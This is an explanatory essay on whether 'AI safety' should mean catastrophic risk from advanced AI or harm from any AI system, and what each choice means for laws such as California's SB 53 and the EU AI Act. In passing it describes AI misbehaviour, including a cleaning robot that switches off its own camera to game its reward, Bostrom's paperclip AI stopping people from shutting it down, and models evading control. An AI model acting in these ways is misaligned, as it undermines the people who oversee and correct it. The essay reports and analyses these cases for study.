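# What AI safety should cover: AGI and superintelligence or all AI systems, and what the choice means for compliance

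## What do the narrow and broad definitions of AI safety say?

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Work under that name ranges from philosophical arguments about machines more intelligent than people to tests of today's chatbots. Governments have founded institutes for it, and legislatures have begun to write it into law.

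People disagree about what the term "AI safety" covers. On the narrow definition, it means preventing catastrophic harm from very capable AI, especially systems that match or far exceed people at cognitive work. On the broad definition, it means preventing or reducing harm of any severity from any AI system, regardless of capability. A hiring program that marks down women's applications is a safety problem only on the broad definition. Researchers can leave this disagreement unresolved for years, but legislators writing an AI safety law have to state which companies it binds and which harms those companies must guard against.

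### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window or a content filter, so that people can use them. Both definitions come from the glossary of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries. One model can be part of many systems. The language model behind a chatbot may also sort job applications for one company and draft clinical notes for another, and the firm that trained it may know little about either use.

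Narrow AI does one task or a few similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess, while general-purpose AI does many different tasks. (This sense of "narrow" is unrelated to the narrow definition of AI safety.) Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the term about as loosely. A statute needs a criterion that companies can measure. California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later rounds of training by the developer.

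The Singapore glossary defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) can do any cognitive work far beyond the human level. Bengio and colleagues set a higher bar for AGI, requiring human performance or better on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", and call such a system hypothetical. An AI that outperformed most lawyers and programmers but kept failing at spatial reasoning might count as AGI under Singapore's definition but not under theirs.

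Definitions of "catastrophic" vary even more, so two people who agree that AI safety is about catastrophes may mean harms of very different sizes. SB 53 requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if a frontier model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that a frontier system is safe, cites a definition that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word only for harms that affect about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people.

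*The AI Risk Spectrum* distinguishes catastrophic risks from existential ones by whether humanity could eventually recover. An existential disaster is worse because it would permanently derail civilisation.

### The wording of the two definitions

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) name and define both positions in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under their broad definition, the "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". This covers harms of any size and systems of any power, so work on biased algorithms, leaked private data and the energy that training consumes belongs to the field as much as work on bioterrorism does.

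Even with a definition this wide, Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about who may legitimately hold power over others through AI, work on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and efforts to build AI that helps people flourish. A decent society may owe a rejected loan applicant an explanation of why an algorithm turned her down, but providing it counts as AI safety only if it also helps to prevent harm.

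*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI and AI safety, similarly defines safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment from what a system does. It adds that nobody can assure the safety of an AI without considering its intended use, since the harms people will accept in a classroom differ from those they will accept in a hospital. This condition is important for law.

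The narrow definition corresponds to what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the "Catastrophic Conception", on which AI safety "exclusively or primarily concerns catastrophic harms from future AI systems". This definition restricts both the kind of harm and the kind of system. Someone who holds the "primarily" version can still accept that the biased hiring program belongs to AI safety, but give it low priority. "Future" is an awkward word for a definition, because systems that lay in the future when Harding and Kirk-Giannini wrote are on sale now. "Very capable" expresses the same concern and won't go out of date as fast. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad conception, and they think the choice matters because the boundaries of a field affect what gets funded and which experts politicians listen to.

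Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which helped to found the field, holds a far more extreme version of the narrow view. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* he follows his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky and counts an AGI as safe if deploying it brings "no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people". This definition is narrow because it doesn't count any smaller harm as a failure. It is also absurdly lax as an engineering standard, since an AGI that was certain to kill 900 million people would pass.

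Soares sets the bar at one half because he expects that anyone who could get the risk below that, with an AGI powerful enough to be of real use, would already have solved most of the problem and could reduce the risk much further with little extra work. The threshold marks where he thinks the difficulty lies, and no regulator could sensibly license a system for meeting it. His usage shows how far "safe" can depart from its ordinary meaning when the feared outcome is large enough.

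### System scope and harm scope

The narrow and broad definitions differ in system scope, which is the range of AI systems that a definition or law covers, and in harm scope, which is the range of harms it covers, by kind and by size. A person can favor a narrow system scope and a broad harm scope, or the reverse.

Both simple and powerful AI systems can cause minor or severe harm. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, gives an example of each level of harm from systems that are far from AGI: a robot that spills water in a laboratory, and a fleet of self-driving cars that all choose unsafe actions because of a fault in their shared software. The table compares these with two examples for frontier models.

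| | Minor harm | Severe or catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple or single-purpose system** | A robot spills water in a laboratory | A shared software flaw makes a whole fleet of self-driving cars crash |
| **Frontier model** | A chatbot invents a fact and its user wastes an afternoon | A model gives expert-level help to someone who is making a biological weapon |

The broad definition covers all four cells, and the narrow definition covers only the one at the bottom right. The crashing cars are an awkward case for the narrow definition because, if they killed 60 people, they would pass SB 53's threshold for deaths but still fall outside the law, since no frontier model was involved. The boundaries between the cells are also blurry. Participants in the NSF workshop pointed out that the robot's spill does more harm in the home of someone who needs care than in a laboratory, so we can't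 judge the size of a harm from the system alone.

Some of the best-known documents in the field fall between the narrow and broad definitions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's agenda, for example, covers a restricted set of systems but a wide range of harms. It is limited to general-purpose AI and expressly excludes self-driving cars, yet its priorities include chatbots that reinforce a vulnerable user's harmful beliefs and tools that make fake nude images of real people, both of which harm one person at a time.

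Bengio and colleagues also cover only general-purpose AI, but they narrowed the range of harms between editions. The 2025 report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 report drops these to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It still has chapters on fraud, job losses and people's growing reliance on AI, so its scope is closer to the narrow definition than before but still broader.

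The table sorts harms by size, but people disagree just as much about which kinds of harm to include. System safety engineers spent decades reducing the risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues, 2025) describes growing pressure from governments and researchers for AI safety to go beyond physical harm and include the ways AI systems reinforce systemic harms. A definition limited to physical harm would exclude a lending program that treats one ethnic group slightly worse, even though across millions of loans it may do more damage than a factory accident.

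### Security and alignment

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and security as resistance to intentional attack. By these definitions, a self-driving car that is safe in ordinary traffic is insecure if a hacker could take it over, and a medical AI that is well protected against data theft is unsafe if it is biased. Many writers divide the terms differently. Bengio and colleagues, for example, include harm from malicious misuse under safety and reserve "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaked source code.

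*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) distinguishes safety from security by who sets the standard. Drawing on the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, Singhal argues that engineers judge safety against the level of risk society will tolerate, whereas they judge security against a policy written by the system's owner. On this account, a developer that keeps its model within the limits it has set has shown that the model is secure, but not yet that anyone is safe.

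Alignment is the tendency of an AI to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It can help make a system safe, but it is not the same as safety, since an AI that helps a poisoner is aligned with his intentions and still dangerous to other people. The essay *Safe AI and moral AI* likewise treats safety as conceptually independent of moral behavior.

### Why the definition matters for compliance

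Compliance means meeting a legal duty and being able to show it, for instance with an audit, a test, a report or a record. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a statute's definitions determine both what the law covers and what authority the enforcing agency has. If a small company's triage software wrongly sends a hospital patient home and the patient dies, this is a "serious incident" under Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, because the term covers any AI system and a single death is enough. California's SB 53 does not cover this case, because it applies to developers of frontier models, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The two laws also require different evidence. For a system that the EU classes as high-risk, the company must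 demonstrate that this particular system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. A large frontier developer in California publishes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of its risk assessments.

SB 53 is a frontier law, meaning its duties fall on developers of the most capable models. A use-based law sets duties according to what an AI system does, such as screening job applicants or guiding medical care, and largely ignores how capable the underlying model is. Frontier laws roughly fit the narrow definition, and use-based laws the broad one. A frontier law also relies on a proxy for danger, such as computation in SB 53, and these proxies become outdated. The Institute for Law & AI notes that US export rules in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, which officials had to update six times within a decade. California's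 legislators seem to have expected a similar problem, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year.

The EU AI Act combines the two kinds of law. Its first draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them as generative AI spread, according to a commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The Act now has one set of duties for high-risk uses and another for providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Article 3 ties that risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the harms it lists include damage to public health and fundamental rights, with no minimum number of deaths. The Act's rules for the most powerful models therefore cover more kinds of harm than California's law.

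## How has the term been used, and which definition fits the field?

The term "AI safety" has two sources. One is the idea of safety that engineers developed through work on aircraft, power stations and factory machines. The other is a fear of machines more intelligent than people, which came from a much smaller group of mathematicians, futurists and philosophers. People still disagree about which meaning came first. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide to the rival camps in Silicon Valley, the phrase once referred to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, although they favour the broad definition, write that the phrase has referred to catastrophic risks from the start.

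### Engineers and futurists

Safety science studies how complex systems fail and hurt people. It usually defines a safe system as one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm, as Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers can rarely remove all risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable, and the acceptable level differs between industries and even between two uses of the same machine.

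"Harm" in this tradition means damage to human health, property or the environment. Damage to health mostly means death, bodily injury and severe psychological trauma. Engineers also study milder mental effects, such as the fatigue and distraction a crowded cockpit display causes a pilot, but largely because distracted pilots make mistakes. International standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles use the same concept of harm. A company that follows such a standard can often cite that as evidence that it has met its legal duties, so the engineering meaning of safety was already tied to a system of compliance when AI came along.

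This older concept matches neither definition of AI safety. Like the broad definition, it applies to any system, however simple. But it leaves out the hiring program that marks down women's applications, because that program causes no injury or physical damage.

Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace the other origin of AI safety. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and so would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge added that the result might be human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to build safe advanced AI. It later turned to the dangers of advanced AI, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

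The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In his best-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the planet into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from switching it off. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide audience, and Burden et al. think the publicity may have helped bring in researchers and money. Work before 2014 was largely theoretical, and experiments on real systems became common only afterwards. Burden et al. call their subject "AI existential safety", and the word "existential" would be redundant if "AI safety" already meant preventing existential disaster.

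### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The two lines met in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper discussed accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. It noted in passing that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of such accidents.

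"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five research problems using the example of an office-cleaning robot. Two arise when the designer gives the robot the wrong goal. If the goal covers only speed, the robot may knock over a vase to finish sooner (a negative side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own camera (reward hacking). The third arises when the designer knows the right goal but can't check constantly whether the robot is meeting it. The robot can't ask the staff about every object before throwing it away, so it has to generalise from a few answers (scalable oversight). The last two concern learning. A robot trying out new methods might put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and one trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office (distributional shift).

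Amodei and colleagues discussed two related research communities. Researchers on "cyber-physical systems" had mathematically verified the collision-avoidance system for aircraft across the United States, but their methods often didn't work for machine learning. The "futurist community", in which they included Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes, had studied very advanced AI at a more philosophical level. Amodei and colleagues thought it unnecessary to invoke superintelligence and warned that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation, but they expected their five problems to matter more as AI became more capable.

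Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, explained the choice in an interview that Conn published as *Transcript* (2016). He wanted to work in the space between scattered technical papers and visionary thinking about the far future. He thought Bostrom's scenarios were roughly what the same five problems would look like in a system more powerful than people. By his account, both sides liked the paper. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had publicly criticised worries about long-term risk, said its writers were "the right people asking the right questions".

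In the same interview, Amodei mentioned a disagreement with "the AI safety community", by which he meant people who worried about extreme scenarios. He preferred problems that researchers could test immediately. So in 2016 Amodei still used "AI safety" in its narrow sense, to refer to other people, although he was lead author of the paper that set much of the field's technical agenda.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example of the broad definition. They are right about the size of harm and the power of the system, since the paper counts a cleaning robot breaking a vase as an accident. Their case is weaker for the kind of harm. The paper supported work on privacy, fairness and security but set it aside as concerning other problems, though it listed these topics near the end under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". Even accidents, the paper's own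 category, were hard to separate from unfairness. After Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, Amodei said in a 2016 interview that this was partly a case of distributional shift, one of the paper's accident problems, because the software had learned mostly from pictures of white people.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe later matched three of the framework's five problems to real cases and looked for what the framework did not adequately address in each. Amodei and colleagues had sorted problems by where in the technical design process things went wrong, so the framework largely leaves out the organisation that deploys a system and the people subject to it.

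### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli give a general account of how the meaning of safety has stretched, using the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who in 2016 described how words for harm come to cover more and more. Vertical creep extends a word to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. People later extended the word vertically to single or unintended acts, and horizontally to adults at work and to messages online.

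To show that the meaning of "safety" has gradually broadened, Fearnley and Habli start from the definition used in safety science. They chose it because many writers treat AI safety as a continuation of that discipline, industrial standards already rely on its definition, and people who work in it broadly agree on what "safety" means.

They then find two horizontal expansions. One extends the term to systemic injustice, such as biased lending or damage to democratic institutions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called in 2023 for an "expansive" definition of AI safety that would include discriminatory hiring software, misinformation and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. The other extends the term to existential risk. That same year, the European Network for AI Safety described the field as safeguarding humanity from uncontrollable AI. On this account,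 neither camp can claim to be defending the original meaning, because both have moved away from it.

The vertical expansion concerns mental health. Engineers used to count trauma and severe psychological injury as harms, and researchers now also test whether chatbots leave people anxious, lonely or dependent on them. Fearnley and Habli suggest that concern for vulnerable users explains much of this change, since a conversation that would not trouble most adults may harm someone who is already ill.

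They trace the creep mainly to the technology. An older nuclear plant was a closed system with well-understood failure modes. A chatbot talks to millions of people about anything, adapts to each one and can cause kinds of harm that older machines couldn't.

They leave open whether the expansion is good or bad. A wider concept encourages companies to look for harms they would otherwise miss and forces them to say which harms they mean when they call a product safe. But it can also make the term cover too much. After the British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the result to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers.

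The argument is persuasive about the word "safety" but less so about the phrase "AI safety". Haslam studied how single concepts changed over time, whereas Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are also comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. Yudkowsky's institute began with superintelligence rather than gradually widening an engineering term, so existential risk was part of that community's concern from the start.

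Classing all existential risk as a new kind of harm is also odd, because a machine that killed everyone would damage human health on any definition. Fearnley and Habli's argument is stronger for the other outcomes that people call existential, in which humanity survives but loses control of its future, because safety engineers of the 1970s had no category for them.

### What published research covers

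Another way to define the field is by what its researchers publish. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work. They looked for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life, such as design, training or deletion.

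After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers. They found another 117 through snowball sampling, which here meant starting from 11 influential papers and following the citations. They then read titles and abstracts, and finally full texts, and kept 383 papers after excluding those that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by the need for safe AI, or were too closely tied to one application to offer general lessons.

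Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The table lists them from most to least frequent, with an example of work on each.

| Type of risk | Example of research |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Detecting inputs that a model is likely to misclassify |
| Lack of monitoring | Checking methods that highlight which parts of an image led to a decision |
| System misspecification | Making a trained model forget particular data |
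| Lack of control enforcement | Training language models on human feedback so that they follow instructions |
| Unsafe exploration | Measuring how well a system avoids dangerous moves while it learns |
| Adversarial attacks | Training models to withstand inputs designed to fool them |
| Non-stationary distributions | Making a model trained on one kind of data work on another |
| Undesirable behaviour | Designing systems that accept correction from people |

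Most of this is ordinary reliability work on existing systems. The type at the bottom includes the questions closest to Bostrom's, such as what happens when an AI can rewrite its own code. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that people shouldn't treat existential risk as the defining concern of AI safety. They fear this framing drives away researchers who care about safety but doubt predictions of catastrophe.

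Their method skews the result, as they partly acknowledge. The search ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so it missed most of the work on today's language models. It also left out most papers without peer review, along with online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. People who worry about superintelligence publish a great deal on those forums, so their work is underrepresented.

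The review also gives only limited support to the broad definition. The search terms did not include "fair", "bias" or "privacy", and none of the eight types is discrimination. The review is good evidence that safety researchers study weak systems and small failures, but it doesn't show whether work on biased hiring belongs to the same field.

### Who works with whom

To see which definition fits the field, we can ask whether the people who study bias and the people who study catastrophe work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They filtered the papers with 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, then had a language model judge which matches were relevant. This left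 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords (44.6% of the total), pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords (45.9%), and mixed otherwise (9.5%). They classified authors by their papers, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. If two groups of about equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about half. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the camps, which they take as a sign that contact between the camps is fragile.

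The divide is probably real, but these figures exaggerate it. Authors' labels come from their papers, and co-authors share a paper, so someone who has written only pure safety papers can't have a co-author who has written only pure ethics papers, whatever the two communities think of each other. This accounts for some of the 83.1%, and shuffling the labels doesn't correct for it. The evidence of fragility is weaker still, because the top 1% of authors already lay on 52.9% of the routes with shuffled labels, and most academic networks depend on a few very productive people.

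The study also reports, less prominently, that 51% of authors with two or more papers had both safety and ethics keywords somewhere in their work, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't capture how researchers influence each other through reading, and that their data leave out journals, most industry reports and preprints.

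The camps do differ in how they explain failure. As Roytburg and Miller describe them, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified goal and look for better control, while ethics researchers blame the social system around the machine and ask whose interests the goal served. In our hiring example, safety researchers would want to fix what the program optimises, while ethics researchers would want to know why the company automated the decision at all.

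Outside universities, the debate has more than two camps, and it has changed quickly. In 2023, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* distinguished people concerned about far-future risks, people alarmed by the chatbots and fake videos already in use, and a third faction. By the next year, the term itself was in dispute. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", a phrase that everyone supports but each side defines for itself. The article was prompted by the departure of the head of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, whose job was to limit harm from advanced AI. Critics accused the industry of putting the spread of its products ahead of its promises to develop them responsibly.

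The narrow definition doesn't mark out a single political camp, because people who agree about the danger from advanced AI may still disagree about whether anyone should build it. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes how a company founded to build AI "safely" now attracts accusations of hypocrisy. Party politics doesn't predict who sides with whom either. Steve Bannon, the right-wing populist, and Elizabeth Warren, the progressive senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre whose funder, Coefficient Giving, is itself a major participant in these disputes.

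### Does only the broad definition explain the field?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They test whether a concept helps to reduce harm and whether it explains why the standard examples of safety research belong together. They think only the broad definition passes the second test. The examples vary widely. Some philosophers ask whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, and some programmers build software that flags unusual inputs. The broad definition connects them by their shared aim of preventing harm from AI.

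They argue that the narrow definition, which limits AI safety to catastrophe, would take in half of technical safety research and arbitrarily exclude the rest. Most of this research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods work the same way whether the harm is large or small. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material.

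They also reject the idea that AI safety is simply a branch of safety engineering, which they call the "Engineering Conception". That definition would exclude the philosophers, who don't use engineering methods. A concept wider than harm prevention would be too broad, because it would include projects with nothing in common.

The argument is weakest where it moves from shared methods to a shared field. Earthquake engineers shake small models of ordinary buildings and record minor tremors, and their methods overlap with those of engineers who study wind or traffic, but their purpose can still be to stop buildings from collapsing in a major earthquake. Someone who holds the narrow definition can likewise treat experiments on current models as the best available means of preventing a later catastrophe. Amodei took this view in his 2016 interview, when he said he hoped that work on present problems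 would shed light on longer-term ones.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this defence depends on an extra assumption, that lessons from today's models will carry over to future ones, and that it would make membership of the field depend on how researchers describe their motives. Two people could run the same experiment on the same model, and only the one who mentioned future catastrophe in the introduction would be doing AI safety. But the broad definition has a similar problem, because it too defines a project by its aim. An engineer who reduces a model's errors to please customers may write the same code as one who does it to protect patients, yet only the second would be doing AI safety.

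Their example also slightly supports their opponents' view, because if hate speech and bomb instructions have a common cause, then studying hate speech is a sensible way to learn how to prevent bomb instructions. The objection doesn't affect the "primarily" version of the narrow definition, which ranks projects without excluding any.

So the broad definition better describes the range of published safety research, especially the systems it covers and the size of the harms it considers. But this doesn't show that everyone in the field shares the broad purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede this when they distinguish the concept researchers profess from the one they apply. Many researchers profess something close to the broad definition but treat work on bias or privacy as marginal.

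### How governments have used the term

Governments first adopted a fairly broad meaning of safety for a limited set of systems. The discussion paper for Britain's 2023 summit dealt with the most capable models. It sorted their risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and counted bias, unfair treatment and disruption to jobs as societal harms. The UK AI Safety Institute, founded the same year, took a similar approach. Fearnley and Habli quote its early description of "safety-relevant properties", which included a system's psychological effects on people, its influence on democracy and its "biased outputs and reasoning".

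The US AI Safety Institute said it existed to advance the "understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". Harding and Kirk-Giannini read this as support for the broad definition. That seems generous because, although the sentence doesn't limit the kind or size of risk, the word "advanced" excludes a simple hiring program.

Both institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it to focus on demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological and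 chemical weapons.

"Security" here includes misuse by a system's own user, such as getting help with a biological weapon, which Bengio and colleagues count under safety. The new names therefore cover much of what the old ones did. The British government removed mainly the societal part of the old remit. This brought the harms the institute covers closer to the narrow definition, though the government justified the change more by national security and crime than by superintelligence.

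The *International AI Safety Report* made a similar change in 2026, when it dropped bias. The 2025 edition did cover bias, so Roytburg and Miller's earlier charge that it largely neglected bias and fairness is too harsh. Government institutes in London and Washington cover the risk that a model might help someone make a nerve agent, but a company worried about its hiring software has to go to regulators whose duties come from discrimination law or from rules on particular uses of AI.

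## Which definition would prevent more harm?

The broad definition fits most published safety research, but it may not be the more useful one. In their other test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept would influence funders and politicians in a way that does more to reduce the harm AI causes.

### Three imagined research communities

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three ways of organising the field. In the "Safe Scenario", funders rank projects by how much harm from AI they expect each to prevent, and politicians consult whoever knows most about preventing it. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", funders and politicians make these choices by considering only catastrophic harm from future systems. In the "Engineering Scenario", any harm counts, but the projects must use engineering methods.

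They expect the Safe Scenario to prevent the most harm, because each of the others neglects useful work. In the Catastrophic Scenario, someone who found a cheap way to stop chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice would be a low priority, even if it might save many patients. In the Engineering Scenario, a philosopher studying whether AI agents would seek power would struggle.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. Funders in the Safe Scenario would still choose it if it prevented more harm than other work, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it does not.

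A narrow definition could protect work on rare disasters from funders' bad judgment. Funders may misjudge in predictable ways, for instance by preferring results they can measure before the grant runs out. Similarly, a city gives its fire brigade a fixed budget partly because the council would find potholes more urgent in a year without fires. If two communities judged equally well, the one that chose projects only by the harm they prevent would do better than one that also restricted which projects were eligible.

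### Weighing a catastrophe against a certain benefit

The simplest argument for the narrow definition is the size of the disasters it covers. Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. Project A would cut the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by 1 in 100,000, averting 100 expected deaths. Project B would certainly save 60 lives, say by correcting a fault in hospital software. On these figures, A is better, but if its effect were half as large, it would avert 50 expected deaths and B would be better.

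| Project A's cut in the chance of disaster | Expected deaths averted by A | Better project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | A |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | A |
| 1 in 200,000 | 50 | B |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | B |

The hospital can check whether its software now works, but nobody can check whether the chance of disaster fell by 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 200,000. Ranking projects by merit therefore doesn't settle the disputed estimate, and two funders who both accept the broad definition could still choose differently. A funder who holds a strict narrow definition will choose A every time without examining the estimate, even if A's real effect is 1 in a million and choosing it saves 50 fewer lives in expectation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right to object to this, but their suspicion that work on catastrophes would rank lower is also an estimate.

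Experts' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI differ by far more than a factor of two. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. These estimates cover the whole risk, and it is even harder to judge how much one project would reduce it.

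Irreversibility strengthens the case for A, because humanity could recover from 10 million deaths but not from extinction. If A's disaster would kill all 8 billion people, A would avert 80,000 expected deaths at the original odds, and would match B even if it cut the risk by only 1 in 133 million. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) adds that if superintelligent AI does threaten humanity, people probably get only one chance to respond correctly. Anyone who also counts the generations that would never be born gets a much larger total. With a total that large, the arithmetic gives little guidance, because almost any project someone can connect to extinction will beat saving 60 people for certain.

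### Can policymakers give speculative risks lower priority?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such calculations in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record and no precise model, so they offer personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

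Catastrophic misalignment is when an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. They argue that a 10% estimate for nuclear war within a decade is different because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation is unlikely to settle it.

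"AI as Normal Technology" argues that an AI catastrophe is unlikely because organisations try out a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. According to the paper, if AI is a normal technology like electricity, entrenched discrimination, job losses and the decline of democracy will be far more important than the catastrophic risks.

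*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that the distinction between speculative and other risks doesn't hold. The project's forecasters expected AI to start a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and new facts about a government's plans could change those estimates just as new facts about AI could change estimates of AI risk. The harms that Narayanan and Kapoor rank higher also count as speculative by this standard, since nobody knows whether AI will weaken social trust or strengthen it.

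The AI Futures Project also argues that ignoring speculative risks would be a mistake even if the distinction were valid. In early March 2020, some people thought a global COVID pandemic was too uncertain to worry about, although the virus was already spreading quickly. The project acknowledges that other scares came to nothing, perhaps including the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. It asks only that people who are very unsure about a danger not act as if they were certain they were safe.

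The asteroid is an odd example for anyone who wants to give speculative risks lower priority. Astronomers rightly responded to the 2% estimate by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask governments to fund research on AI's risks and to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. They mainly oppose drastic restrictions, such as limits on who may build powerful models, because these would concentrate power and could make other harms worse. The AI Futures Project reads their essay as advice to neglect catastrophic misalignment, but admits that the essay doesn't explicitly recommend this.

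The two sides are closer on research than on restrictions. A government that funds research into a danger that may not exist risks only the money. To license or block companies because of that danger, it needs reasons that people who doubt the danger can accept. The narrow definition is therefore easier to defend as a guide for research budgets than as a basis for restricting companies.

### The 2026 break-ins

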